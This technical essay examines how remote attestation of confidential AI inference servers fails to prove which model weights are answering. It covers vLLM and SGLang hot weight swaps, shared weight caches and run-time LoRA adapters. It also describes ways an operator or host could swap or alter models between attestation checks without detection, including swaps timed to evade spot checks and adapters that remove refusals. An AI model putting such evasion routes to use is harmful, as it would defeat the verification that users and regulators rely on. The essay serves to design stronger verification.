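# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in attested AI model serving

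## What an attestation report measures, and when

Remote attestation is a procedure by which one computer gives another signed evidence about the software it started with. AI companies and cloud providers use it for inference, the running of a trained model on users' inputs, because users cannot otherwise inspect what runs on a distant server. The evidence describes only the moment when the machine starts and the hardware records its software. An inference server usually reads its model weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour) from a disk some time later. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because something can change after a system checks it and before the system uses it.

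In model serving, the gap matters to anyone who needs to know which model is answering. A company may have tested one set of weights and approved only those for its customers. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers a regulatory case in which an AI developer declares that a data centre runs only certain models, and an inspector has to rule out that a different model did the work. In both cases the approval applies to particular weights, and a genuine, correctly signed report about the server's startup may not show whether those are the weights in use.

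### Confidential VMs and their attestation reports

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer defined in software that shares a physical machine with others. The hypervisor, the program that creates VMs, can ordinarily read their memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that no software on the host (the physical machine and its hypervisor) can reach. Intel sells this feature as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD as SEV-SNP. The host still manages the VM's memory, disks and devices, as Gloria Z explains, but can read only ciphertext from the memory. An isolated region of this kind is called a trusted execution environment, and the wider field is called confidential computing.

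Isolation helps a remote user only if the user also knows what is inside the isolated region. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's overview of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues divide the process among three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. For a user of an AI service, one client program often fills the last two roles, so "verifier" here covers both.

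The evidence is an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, describes how a quote is produced. Software inside the VM first gets a local report from the processor, which nobody off the machine can verify. The quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed program outside the VM, then turns the local report into a quote and signs it with a key backed by Intel's certificates. On AMD processors, the VM requests its report from the SEV-SNP firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The operator, which configures and administers the inference service, does not sign the report on either platform.

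When the report arrives, the verifier follows the certificates up to the chip vendor's root certificate and checks the signature. It then compares the measurements in the report with reference values, the hashes it expects from an approved build. Finally, it looks at a free field called report data.

### The launch measurement and report data

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or data, a short value that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the input changes. The launch measurement is the hash of the confidential VM's initial contents, and it doesn't change after the VM starts. In AMD's report it is 48 bytes long, according to the field sizes in Debian's *abi.go*, a source file that sets out the report's layout.

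The four components that matter most are the firmware, the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel command line. The firmware runs first, prepares the virtual hardware and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The initial RAM disk is a small file system that the kernel unpacks into memory so that it has programs to run before any real disk is available. The kernel command line is a string of settings passed to the kernel at boot. How these components end up in the report differs by platform. On Intel hardware, the launch measurement typically covers only the firmware, and the boot process adds the later components to runtime measurement registers, which software can extend with new hashes but cannot set to a chosen value. CENSUS bundled a kernel, initial RAM disk and command line into a single file, worked out the expected values and compared them with a live report. The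 register RTMR1 matched exactly. The firmware's measurement could also be reproduced with a Google tool, although Google does not publish the firmware's source code.

Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes a broader design on AMD hardware. Secret Network hashes the firmware, kernel, command line and initial RAM disk in sequence, then adds the root file system and a configuration file that lists the containers to start. If that file names a model, the measurement would fix only the name, and the model's bytes may sit on another disk or in a download. Startup settings can also go unmeasured. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private inference design and treated unmeasured environment variables and invocation arguments as a major source of vulnerabilities.

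The weights are usually left out of the measurement by design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design in which the attested program is a generic loader that receives the weights after it starts and can serve many different models. The design excludes secrets from the measured image because anyone who obtains the image could extract them. Public weights don't carry this risk, but packing a very large model into the initial RAM disk would mean copying all of it into memory before the operating system could start. Each new model would also need a new image and reference value.

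A correct launch measurement can come from a different machine than the one the user is connected to. To link the report to that connection, software in the VM fills the 64-byte report data field, usually with a hash of a nonce (a random number the verifier chooses for this exchange) and a public key. In CENSUS's test, the client sent a nonce, and the server generated a key pair and a certificate. The returned report contained the nonce and the certificate's hash in its report data. The client then opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server presented the same certificate.

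The hardware signs these 64 bytes without interpreting them, so their meaning depends on the software that wrote them. A loader could put a hash of some weights there, and the signature would prove only that software in this VM supplied that hash. In the last step of CENSUS's procedure, the client uploaded its workload to the server after both the processor and the GPU had passed attestation, so neither report could have measured it.

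### What GPU attestation covers

Large models run mostly on GPUs, but a GPU's attestation report does not identify the weights in its memory. NVIDIA's H100 has its own hardware identity. According to ACM Queue, the chip measures its firmware as it boots, sets up a secure session with the driver inside the confidential VM, and produces a signed set of measurements. Intel documents a setup with two independent verifiers. Intel's service appraises the confidential VM, and NVIDIA's compares the GPU evidence with NVIDIA's reference values.

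NVIDIA lists what those values cover in the documentation of its reference-value service:

- static hardware configuration
- firmware and video BIOS (the firmware stored on the card)
- hardware initialisation states
- runtime or dynamic states of the GPU
- driver microcode, meaning firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed opaque data, a proprietary structure

The list of measurements does not include model weights. The entry for "runtime" states probably does not cover them either, because NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the video BIOS, before any customer has picked a model. A hash of the customer's weights could not match a value fixed at that stage. NVIDIA does not explicitly exclude weights, so this is an inference from the list and from how the company produces the values, but I think it is a safe one.

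NVIDIA's GPU attestation covers only a narrow part of a model server. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its video BIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, and that attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. CENSUS reached the same conclusion and left the driver's integrity to be protected on the processor side, for example by a disk whose blocks the kernel verifies on each read. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents the fields of a GPU attestation result, which include the driver version, the video BIOS version, and whether the measurements and the nonce matched. A server with an approved model and a server with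 an altered one can return identical values in all of these fields.

### One model, six moments

In this example, an operator serves an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, from one confidential VM with enough GPU memory attached. The model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its files total 140 GB. The following events occur in order.

| Moment | Event | What the report at t1 can reflect |
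| --- | --- | --- |
| t0 | The host launches the confidential VM | The launch measurement, in full |
| t1 | The verifier accepts the attestation report | The verifier's nonce and the server's public key |
| t2 | The server reads the 140 GB of weights from disk | Only the code that will do the reading |
| t3 | The server loads a LoRA adapter, a small set of matrices that changes the model's behaviour | Only whether the measured code allows it |
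| t4 | Someone replaces the weights without restarting the server | Only whether the measured code offers a way to do it |
| t5 | The server answers a user's request | Nothing about the weights it uses |

If the launch measurement covers both the expected hash and a loader that rejects any file with a different hash, the verifier can reason at t1 about what that loader will do at t2. To do this, the verifier needs the source code, a reproducible build, and confidence that the loader keeps running as written. Without them, the report at t1 identifies only a program that could load many different models.

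Moving t1 later does not change the launch measurement in the report. A user who connects after t4 and requests a new report receives the same measurement as a user who connected before t2, because nothing since t0 has altered it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) makes a similar point about cloud customers in general, who often receive guarantees about the platform and the launch state, with little or no visibility into the code that executes inside the VM.

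### The gap

The definition can now take an exact form. Let r be the approved hash of the weights, let w_check be the bytes that some program hashes, and let w_use be the weights that produce the answer at t5. A successful check establishes that

H(w_check) = r

where H is the hash function. Since nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, w_check must be the approved model. The user, however, cares about w_use, and the equation does not contain it. The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the period in which w_use can come to differ from w_check although the check itself was correct. In the example the report at t1 contains no H(w_check) for the weights at all, so the operator has to add a check of the files before the definition even applies to them.

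Suppose a start script inside the VM hashes the files shortly before the server loads them. Changes can then occur in three intervals.

Between t0 and the script's check, the files are on a disk that the launch measurement does not cover. Anyone who can write to that disk can alter them. Unless a reliable check detects the change before loading, the server will load the altered files.

The script reads the files once to hash them, and the server then reads them again to load them. At 2 GB per second, each pass over 140 GB takes 70 seconds, so each byte is loaded over a minute after it is hashed. If a byte changes in that time, the altered version reaches the GPU even though the check passed. Gloria Z warns of a related mistake, hashing the weights too early in the loading process, before a step such as quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) changes their values.

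From the end of loading at t2 until t5, the weights in memory determine the model's output. The adapter at t3 and the replacement at t4 both come in this period. The files on disk may stay unchanged throughout, in which case hashing them again at t5 would still return r even though a different model is answering.

### Why a fresh nonce does not help

Verifiers include a nonce to prevent replay, in which an attacker stores a report from a healthy machine and presents it later on behalf of another. If the signed report contains the verifier's own random number, the verifier knows that the signature is newer than the number. Birkholz and colleagues note that the nonce dates the whole set of claims at once, and that the verifier cannot tell how much time passed between the creation of a claim and its collection. They add that the values may come from long before the signature, and that the signer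 is responsible for ensuring they are still fresh.

*Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, gives the example of a bootloader. A new nonce requires the attester to generate a new signature, but the signed measurement of the bootloader would normally change only when somebody updates the bootloader.

Suppose the VM in the example launches on 1 September and a user requests a report on 22 September. The signature is a few seconds old, but the launch measurement is three weeks old. If the operator had replaced the weights on 10 September, the user would see no difference in the report. A client that requested a report every minute would get a new valid signature each time, but always over the same 48-byte launch measurement.

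Timestamps do not solve the problem either. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a separate timestamp on each claim, which would show how old the measurement is, but they note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside. Even with a perfect clock, the user would learn only that the measurement dates from 1 September. They also acknowledge that in any attestation scheme, the attester's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, and a freshness rule can only narrow the window to a length the verifier will accept.

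### Who could change the model

Confidential computing is designed to treat the host as an adversary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the machine that launches it and the storage that holds the weights. This attacker cannot write chosen values into the VM's encrypted memory, but supplies the virtual disk and the network, and so can return altered bytes when the server reads its weights at t2 or an adapter at t3.

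An operator may not need to attack anything. If the inference server accepts an administrative command to load an adapter or new weights, the operator can issue it, and the measured software will carry it out as designed. The motive may be innocent, such as a routine update, and the user's approved model is gone all the same. (The "platform operator" in NVIDIA's documents is somebody else, namely the party that runs the physical machines, which belongs with the host here.)

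Compromised software inside the VM has the widest reach. An attacker who exploits a bug in the inference server or the kernel can run code inside the encryption boundary. Gloria Z notes that a compromised kernel could modify programs, swap shared libraries or alter configuration files after boot without changing the launch measurement. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes vulnerable inference code inside the VM from its protections, along with a malicious VM image from the model provider.

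The example assumes that the processor isolates the VM's memory and that nobody can forge a report. These are generous assumptions. NVIDIA says its design does not cover side channels or physical attacks, and CENSUS found that Intel could re-sign an altered report with a valid certificate chain, though it is unlikely to do so. An attacker who exploited one of these weaknesses could forge the report at t1. The changes at t2, t3 and t4 work even on a processor with no flaws.

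## Replacing the weights of a running inference server

The replacement at t4 does not require a break-in. The open-source inference servers vLLM and SGLang have documented interfaces for weight swaps, which replace a model's weights without a restart. Their developers built these interfaces for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An inference server runs the model to produce the answers, so it needs the adjusted weights after each training step. Otherwise, as Hao, Hegde and colleagues explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, the answers come from an old version of the model and give the trainer less useful feedback.

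Restarting the server after every training step would take too long. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported in its August 2026 post *Fast Engine Recovery* that an ordinary start of a trillion-parameter model takes 8.8 minutes. Hao and colleagues describe a training run of more than 100 steps. At 8.8 minutes each, 100 restarts would take almost 15 hours.

A company that serves a finished model but does no training may well run the same software. Its operator could then use the same calls to install any other model with the same architecture.

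### How the two servers exchange weights

vLLM's *Weight Transfer* sets out the calls that a trainer makes to the server. With the pause and resume calls around them, a swap runs as follows:

1. The trainer opens a communication channel to the server's GPU processes. It does this once, before training begins.
2. A pause call stops the server from generating text.
3. A start call prepares the server to receive weights.
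4. One or more update calls transfer the weights, in batches if necessary.
5. A finish call runs any remaining processing, such as quantization, and can attach a version label.
6. A resume call restarts generation.

The sender usually broadcasts the weights between GPUs through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. vLLM also supports shared memory on a single GPU, checkpoints from object storage, and sparse patches that change only selected weights. Programs other than trainers can send weights too. For example, the vLLM developers provide a testing tool that pushes a model from a local disk into a running server, then compares the server's answers and its accuracy on a set of maths problems before and after the update.

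SGLang has three calls for updating a model's weights. The first gives the server a path on disk, and the server loads whatever model it finds there. The second passes the weights from a training process on the same machine, and the third receives them over the network from a group of training machines. The last two work only between a "begin" and an "end" call, which ensure that the server converts the new weights into the layout its GPU code expects but do not establish where the weights came from.

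Neither interface, as documented, compares the new weights with an approved hash. Hao and colleagues show an update request that lists the names, data types and shapes of the incoming weights. A different model with the same architecture would match on all three. SGLang can optionally check model files against a list of checksums at startup, but its update requests have no field for a checksum.

Some servers never read the weights from disk. SGLang can start without weights and wait for an update call to supply them. LMSYS (2025) describes another option, in which a new server copies its weights from a running server. In the example from the previous section, the server would then read no file at t2, and a script that hashed the 140 GB on disk would check bytes the server never uses.

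### Access to the update calls

vLLM's HTTP endpoints for weight transfer require the operator to set an environment variable, VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1, which turns on development features. In vLLM's *Security*, the developers tell operators never to set it in production. However, the same document lists the weight-update endpoint outside the group that needs development mode, among endpoints that anyone who can reach the server may call without an API key. The two accounts conflict. The flag is probably required, since both the weight-transfer documentation and the post by Hao and colleagues mention it, but a verifier would have to confirm this in the exact build.

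The flag also leaves open a second way to start a weight update, through vLLM's optional gRPC interface, a separate network port for calls between programs. This interface is off unless the operator assigns it a port. Once on, it can start an update if the operator has configured a transfer method. It has no authentication, and the developers advise operators to keep it on a private network.

SGLang uses a separate administrator key for weight updates. Without one, it returns an error for every update call, and customers' ordinary API key does not unlock these calls. This access control matters because the weight endpoints have had serious flaws. In July 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published six flaws in SGLang. One let outsiders copy a model's weights from servers without API keys, and another let a malicious model file run code during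 an update from disk. No patches were available at the time.

All these safeguards protect the operator from outsiders. They do little to help a user tell whether the operator has changed the model, because the operator sets the flag and holds the key.

### Answers that come from two models

A server may be halfway through many answers when an update arrives. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to pause. The server can abort the unfinished requests, let the running ones finish first, or freeze them and continue after the update. With the last option, which vLLM calls "keep", the server also queues new requests, so a user would notice only a delay.

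A frozen request continues on the new weights. Let x be the user's prompt and y_i the i-th token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word). If the pause comes after token k, then

y_i ~ p(· | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1); w_old) for i ≤ k

y_i ~ p(· | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1); w_new) for i > k

where p is the model's probability distribution over the next token. For such an answer, w_use from the previous section is no longer a single set of weights. The old model's words also remain in the text and influence what the new model writes next.

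The KV cache can make a single token depend on both models. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the server doesn't have to process all of it again for each new token. If the operator clears the cache during the pause, the server recomputes these results with w_new. If the operator keeps it, the server uses w_new to generate later tokens from results computed with the old weights, and neither model alone would have produced those tokens in the same way. During SGLang's "in_place" pause, the server cannot clear the cache because the paused requests need it to continue.

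Even a request that arrives after the swap can depend on the old model. Servers reuse cached results between requests that start with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. vLLM identifies cached blocks by hashes that do not cover the weights, so if the cache is not cleared during the swap, a new request can use the old model's results.

vLLM's example script *RLHF Async New APIs* replaces a server's weights while it is answering prompts. The server starts with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and receives 13 prompts. Once any answer reaches ten tokens, the script pauses all of them, replaces the weights with those of Qwen3-1.7B, and resumes generation. It then starts a new server with Qwen3-1.7B, gives it each prompt and the tokens generated before the swap, and compares the two servers' continuations. On NVIDIA GPUs, the test passes only if every token matches. A server that passes is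 in effect running the second model, although it started with the first.

### Version labels

Both servers can report which weights produced which tokens. If an operator labels the old weights "v1" and the new ones "v2", and swaps them after ten tokens, a 110-token answer is labeled "v1" for tokens 0 to 9 and "v2" for tokens 10 to 109. vLLM includes these ranges in its chat responses if the client requests them. The ranges are useful for a trainer that needs to track which version of the model generated each part of an answer.

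In vLLM, a version label is any string the operator chooses. The server does not check the label or calculate it from the weights, so it is not a measurement of them. One endpoint, /update_weight_version, changes only the label. The weights can also change without the label changing, since the label is optional when an update finishes. An operator could install different weights, attach the old label, and send users an answer marked "v1" throughout. SGLang works in much the same way, and its label is "default" if the operator never sets one.

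Copying the label into the report data would not help, because the hardware signs whatever string it receives. To turn the label into evidence, attested code would have to hash the weights it received, write the label itself, and refuse all other changes to it.

### How long a swap takes

LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* compares ways to update the weights of Kimi K2, whose trillion parameters take up about 1 TB. Reading them from disk takes several minutes. In the test, a broadcast over NCCL took 53.3 seconds, and a direct transfer took 7.2 seconds using RDMA, which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the second machine's processor. The developers timed the interval between pausing and resuming the server, on machines with eight H100 GPUs each and an InfiniBand network.

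Smaller models take less time. GLM-4.5-Air, the closest match to the 70-billion-parameter example, has 106 billion parameters and took 5.0 seconds by broadcast and 2.6 seconds by direct transfer. LMSYS does not report a test inside confidential VMs, where encryption could slow these transfers or rule out direct writes.

At these speeds, spot checks offer little protection. Suppose a user sends test questions once a minute to check whether the approved model is answering. At 7.2 seconds per transfer, an operator could replace even the trillion-parameter model and restore it with less than 15 seconds of transfer time, leaving about 45 seconds between checks when the other model answers.

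Direct transfers also limit where the weights can be checked. The receiving processor takes no part in copying the data, so the code that handles update requests could not hash the weights as they arrive. It would have to read them from GPU memory afterwards.

### Weights that outlast the server process

An inference server can restart without reloading the model's weights from disk. SGLang's weight cache, which LMSYS introduced in August 2026, is a separate process that loads the weights once and keeps them in GPU memory. A restarted server maps that memory into its own address space. For Ling-2.6-1T, another trillion-parameter model, the cache cut loading time from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds, and total startup time from 8.8 minutes to about 32 seconds.

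Before mapping the weights, the server compares its configuration with a fingerprint that the cache process recorded. According to LMSYS, the fingerprint covers the model's path and revision, its architecture, how it is divided among GPUs, the quantization settings, the number format and the software environment. If the two don't match, the server loads the weights afresh from disk or raises an error. The published list does not include a hash of the weights.

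This creates a new version of the gap. Suppose an operator puts altered weights at the approved path, lets the cache process load them, and then restores the approved files. The operator restarts the server with a start script that hashes the files on disk. The check passes because H(w_check) = r. The fingerprint also matches, because the path and settings are the same, so the server maps the altered weights. This works without any file changing between the check and the restart, because the script hashes the copy on disk while the server uses the copy held by the cache process.

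Several servers can share one cached copy, so a change to that copy would affect all of them. The developers also plan to let the cache process update weights in place. NVIDIA's Dynamo framework for running inference servers has a similar feature in preview. NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* describes an idle second server that shares the active server's weights in GPU memory and takes over if the active server fails.

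### Reports before and after a swap

Return to the 70-billion-parameter example, and suppose that the operator swaps the weights between two users' attestation requests.

| Time | Event | Launch measurement | Report data | Weights in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | User A requests a report | m | Hash of A's nonce and the server's key | Approved |
| 10:05:00 | The operator pauses the server and sends new weights | No report | No report | None, while paused |
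| 10:05:05 | The server resumes | No report | No report | Replacement |
| 10:10:00 | User B requests a report | m | Hash of B's nonce and the server's key | Replacement |

Both reports contain the launch measurement m, and their report data differ only because the users chose different nonces. The server process has kept running, so it can keep its key and A's encrypted connection can stay open. If A had a request in progress at 10:05, the first part of the answer came from the approved model and the rest from its replacement.

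Software on Intel hardware could record the swap by extending a runtime measurement register. The documented update sequences for vLLM and SGLang don't include that step, so an unmodified server would leave those registers unchanged too.

### Configurations that rule out a swap

Attestation can rule out a swap at t4 if the measured configuration disables every way to update the weights and nothing outside the measurement can enable one. The age of the launch measurement then doesn't matter. If the software that started on 1 September could not replace its weights, and the same software is still running on 22 September, the verifier can conclude that no swap took place in between.

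The first condition requires a complete list of the update paths. For vLLM, SGLang and Dynamo, where NVIDIA documents another route to SGLang's update-from-disk call, it includes at least these:

| Path | What makes it available |
| --- | --- |
| vLLM's HTTP update endpoints | The development-mode environment variable |
| vLLM's gRPC interface | A port setting and a configured transfer method |
| Additional vLLM endpoints | An installed plugin that the operator has enabled by name |
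| SGLang's update endpoints | An administrator key |
| SGLang's update from disk through Dynamo | Dynamo's own control server |
| SGLang's weight cache, at a server restart | A startup option |

Endpoints that load adapters have separate settings and belong on the list too.

The second condition is harder to meet. Several of these settings are environment variables, so an unmeasured variable could reopen a path that the measured files had closed. vLLM loads endpoint plugins only by name, but it loads any installed general plugins by default, so the measurement has to cover the installed packages. vLLM also loads the contents of its cache directories without a cryptographic check, and some of the file formats can run code. If such a directory is on a disk supplied by the host, the host could use it to run its own program inside the VM and change the weights from there.

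The vLLM developers recommend placing a proxy in front of the server that forwards only approved endpoints. The proxy helps a remote verifier only if it runs inside the confidential VM, the launch measurement covers its rules, and no other route leads to the server. An operator could reconfigure a proxy outside the VM without changing the attestation report. Removing the update code from the image is safer than disabling it, because a forgotten setting can't then re-enable it. Flaws like those CERT/CC published could still give an attacker control of the server process and therefore the weights.

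An operator who accepts these restrictions has to restart the server to change models, which is reasonable for a service that updates its model every few months but not for a training run. The restrictions also preserve whichever weights the server loaded at t2, so if the host altered the files before then, the server will keep serving the altered model until it restarts.

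## Loading LoRA adapters at run time

An operator can change a model's answers without replacing any of its weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). It keeps the weights of the original model, known as the base model, fixed and trains a small set of extra matrices, called an adapter, to work with them. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it in *LoRA* (2021) so that companies would not have to store a complete copy of a large model for every task. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a server can load an adapter at t3, after the verifier has accepted the attestation report.

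### The arithmetic of an adapter

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices. Where a matrix has an adapter, its output becomes

output = W0 x + (α/r) B A x

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the input, a vector of k numbers.
- W0 is the base model's weight matrix, with d rows and k columns.
- A is a trained matrix with r rows and k columns.
- B is a trained matrix with d rows and r columns.
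- r is the rank, usually a small number such as 16. (It is unrelated to the approved hash r in the definition of the gap.)
- α is a constant. The ratio α/r, called the scale, sets how strongly the adapter contributes.

Matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the d numbers of the output. Training starts with B at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

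Suppose W0 is an 8192 × 8192 matrix, with 67.1 million parameters. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 8192 = 131,072 parameters each, or 262,144 together, which is 0.39% of the number in W0. At two bytes per parameter, A and B take up about 0.5 MB, compared with 134 MB for W0. A whole adapter modifies many such matrices. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. The larger adapter has about 1% as many parameters as the model.

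But the product BA is 8192 by 8192, the same size as W0, so adding it to W0 can change all 67.1 million weights. The low rank restricts the pattern of the changes, because every row of BA is a combination of the same 16 rows of A, but not how many weights change or by how much.

### Why the base model's hash is not enough

A server that keeps the adapter separate from the base weights W0 computes W0 x and (α/r) B A x and adds the results. W0 does not change on disk or in GPU memory, so a program that hashes it in either place gets the approved value. But the output also depends on A and B, which the hash does not cover.

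A very small adapter can substantially change a model's performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of LoRA in which many layers share a few trained numbers. They used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Ordinary supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

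The size of this gain is uncertain. Another table in the paper, whose baseline comes from a different team's work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%. In that table, the average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues also suggest that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the adapter may mostly bring out an ability the model already had. That would not reassure a verifier, who wants to know how the model behaves regardless of where its abilities came from.

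A small adapter can also change which requests a model refuses. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. A rank-1 adapter made the models about as safe as retraining all their weights did, and preserved more of their reasoning ability. The method worked less well on a small model without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning, including with LoRA, weakened models' existing safeguards. A company that has tested the base model's refusals therefore can't assume that the model will refuse the same requests with an unknown adapter loaded.

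### How servers load adapters

The simplest method is to load adapters when the server starts. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the operator lists each adapter's name and location on the command line. In its example, the location is a repository on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Measuring this command line would cover the repository's name but not its files, which the repository's owner could still change before the server downloads them.

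The operator can also add adapters while the server runs. If the operator sets the environment variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to True, the server accepts requests at /v1/load_lora_adapter that give an adapter's name and path. The load_inplace option replaces an existing adapter and keeps its name. A user who sends the same request for "my-adapter" before and after the replacement gets answers from different weights.

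A resolver plugin, an add-on that searches for adapters, lets the server load an adapter without a load command. When a request names an adapter that the server has not loaded, the plugin looks for it and the server loads what the plugin finds. vLLM includes one plugin for a local folder and another for Hugging Face, and operators can write their own. If several are active, the server uses the first match. Which weights the server loads depends on who controls the place where the plugin looks. If the local folder is on a disk supplied by the host, the host can decide which weights a given name refers to.

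Services with many adapters often keep them in cloud storage. Anyscale's *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs* describes a setup in which a request specifies the base model and adapter as "base:adapter", where "adapter" is the name of a folder in Amazon, Google or Microsoft storage. The server keeps a limited number of adapters in memory and discards the least recently used. If a later request specifies a discarded adapter, the server has to load it again, and the files may have changed in the meantime.

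NVIDIA's Dynamo can load adapters from local files, Amazon-compatible storage or Hugging Face. In NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the reply to a successful load contains the adapter's name and a numeric ID, but no hash of the adapter's contents. Such an ID may not depend on the weights. For example, vLLM's sample plugin for Amazon storage derives the ID from the adapter's name alone.

The vLLM developers warn that loading adapters at run time "should not be used in production unless it is an isolated, fully trusted environment". They also call downloads from Hugging Face through the plugin insecure. A confidential VM is isolated from the host, but I don't think that fully meets the developers' condition, because the adapters come from outside the VM and the operator can still call the load endpoint.

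A verifier can't assume that production servers follow this advice. AIBrix is a toolkit for running models on server clusters. *Lora Dynamic Loading*, from the documentation of an early release, promotes run-time loading for production use and requires operators to turn on the same environment variable. To rule out a new adapter at t3, a verifier has to know that variable's value, which plugins are enabled and where they search.

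### What identifies a base model with an adapter

To identify the model that answered one request, a verifier needs five pieces of information:

1. the hash of the base model
2. the hash of the adapter
3. the scale, α/r
4. whether the server merged the adapter into the base weights or applied it separately
5. which adapter the request selected

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system that runs a private adapter inside a confidential VM. The paper adds the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A different tokenizer gives the model different tokens for the same prompt.

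The scale is easy to miss because it is usually not in the file that holds A and B. Anyscale lists two files for each adapter, one with the trained weights and one with settings such as the rank and the scaling. An adapter with rank 16 and α = 32, for example, has a scale of 2. Changing α to 0 in the settings file turns the adapter off without changing the hash of the weights file. If the adapter was meant to make the model refuse certain requests, the model would lose those refusals. The adapter's hash should therefore cover both files.

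Some settings that affect the model's output are in neither file. vLLM has a startup option that applies adapters only to selected parts of the model. For models that divide some layers into separate "experts", another setting specifies which of two ways the adapter's weights are arranged. In the mode that accepts both arrangements, the server uses this setting without checking it. If the value is wrong, the weights go in the wrong places and the model produces garbage, but loading raises no error. Two servers with identical base and adapter files can therefore give different answers.

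Merging creates another problem. The server calculates

W' = W0 + (α/r) B A

and uses W' in place of W0, which avoids extra work for each token. But W' has a different hash from W0, so a check of the weights in memory against the base model's hash now fails, even if the verifier has approved both the base model and the adapter. The verifier would need a separate reference value for W', calculated with the same number format and the same rounding.

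Hu and colleagues point out that a server can switch tasks by subtracting one adapter's product from the merged weights and adding another's. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction restores the base weights W0, but in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, it may not. For example, if a weight is 1 and an adapter adds 0.003, the result rounds back to 1. When the server later subtracts 0.003, it gets 0.997, which rounds to about 0.9961. The hash of the base weights then no longer matches, although nobody tampered with them. A server can avoid this by keeping an untouched copy of the base weights or by never merging.

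### Two tenants on one server

Suppose a hospital and a bank both use the 70-billion-parameter server, each with its own adapter. The server applies the adapters separately, so it can process a request from each customer in the same batch. For one weight matrix, it calculates

hospital: W0 x_h + s_h B_h A_h x_h

bank: W0 x_b + s_b B_b A_b x_b

where s is each adapter's scale. Both customers request an attestation report while this batch is running, and both receive the same launch measurement. A runtime measurement register would not separate them either. If the server had extended it with a hash of each adapter, both reports would contain the same register value, which would show that the server had loaded both adapters. Since two different models are in use at the same moment, no single value for the whole machine can identify the one that answered the hospital.

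The name in the hospital's request does not establish which adapter, if any, the server applied. When a Dynamo user asks for an adapter but gets an answer from the base model, NVIDIA suggests checking that the name matches exactly and that the worker handling the request has loaded the adapter. If a service uses one group of workers to process prompts and another to generate answers, both groups need the adapter. In vLLM, an operator can also assign a default adapter to a type of input, such as audio, and the server applies it automatically whenever that input is present. If a prompt contains several types of input that each have a default, the server applies none of the defaults.

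### A signed record for each request

The hospital needs evidence about its own request. The server could produce it by signing a record with a key generated inside the confidential VM:

record = (n, H(request), H(answer), H(base), H(adapter), α/r, mode)

Here n is a nonce chosen by the hospital, and "mode" records whether the server merged the adapter or applied it separately. H(adapter) covers the weights and settings files. The report data contains a hash of the public key, which links the signature to a particular confidential VM. After checking the report, the hospital checks the signature and nonce, hashes its own copies of the request and answer, and compares the remaining fields with the model it approved.

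Existing designs supply much of this record. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that signs a hash of the system prompt, the inputs, the model's measurement and the output, together with a nonce. The measurement covers a base model and one adapter, which the system hashes once at startup. This is enough for a server with a single, fixed adapter. On the shared server, the signing code would have to include the hash of the adapter used for each request. Hashing only at startup also leaves a gap between check and use.

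*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a timestamp from an outside authority, so an auditor can establish when the model produced an evaluation.

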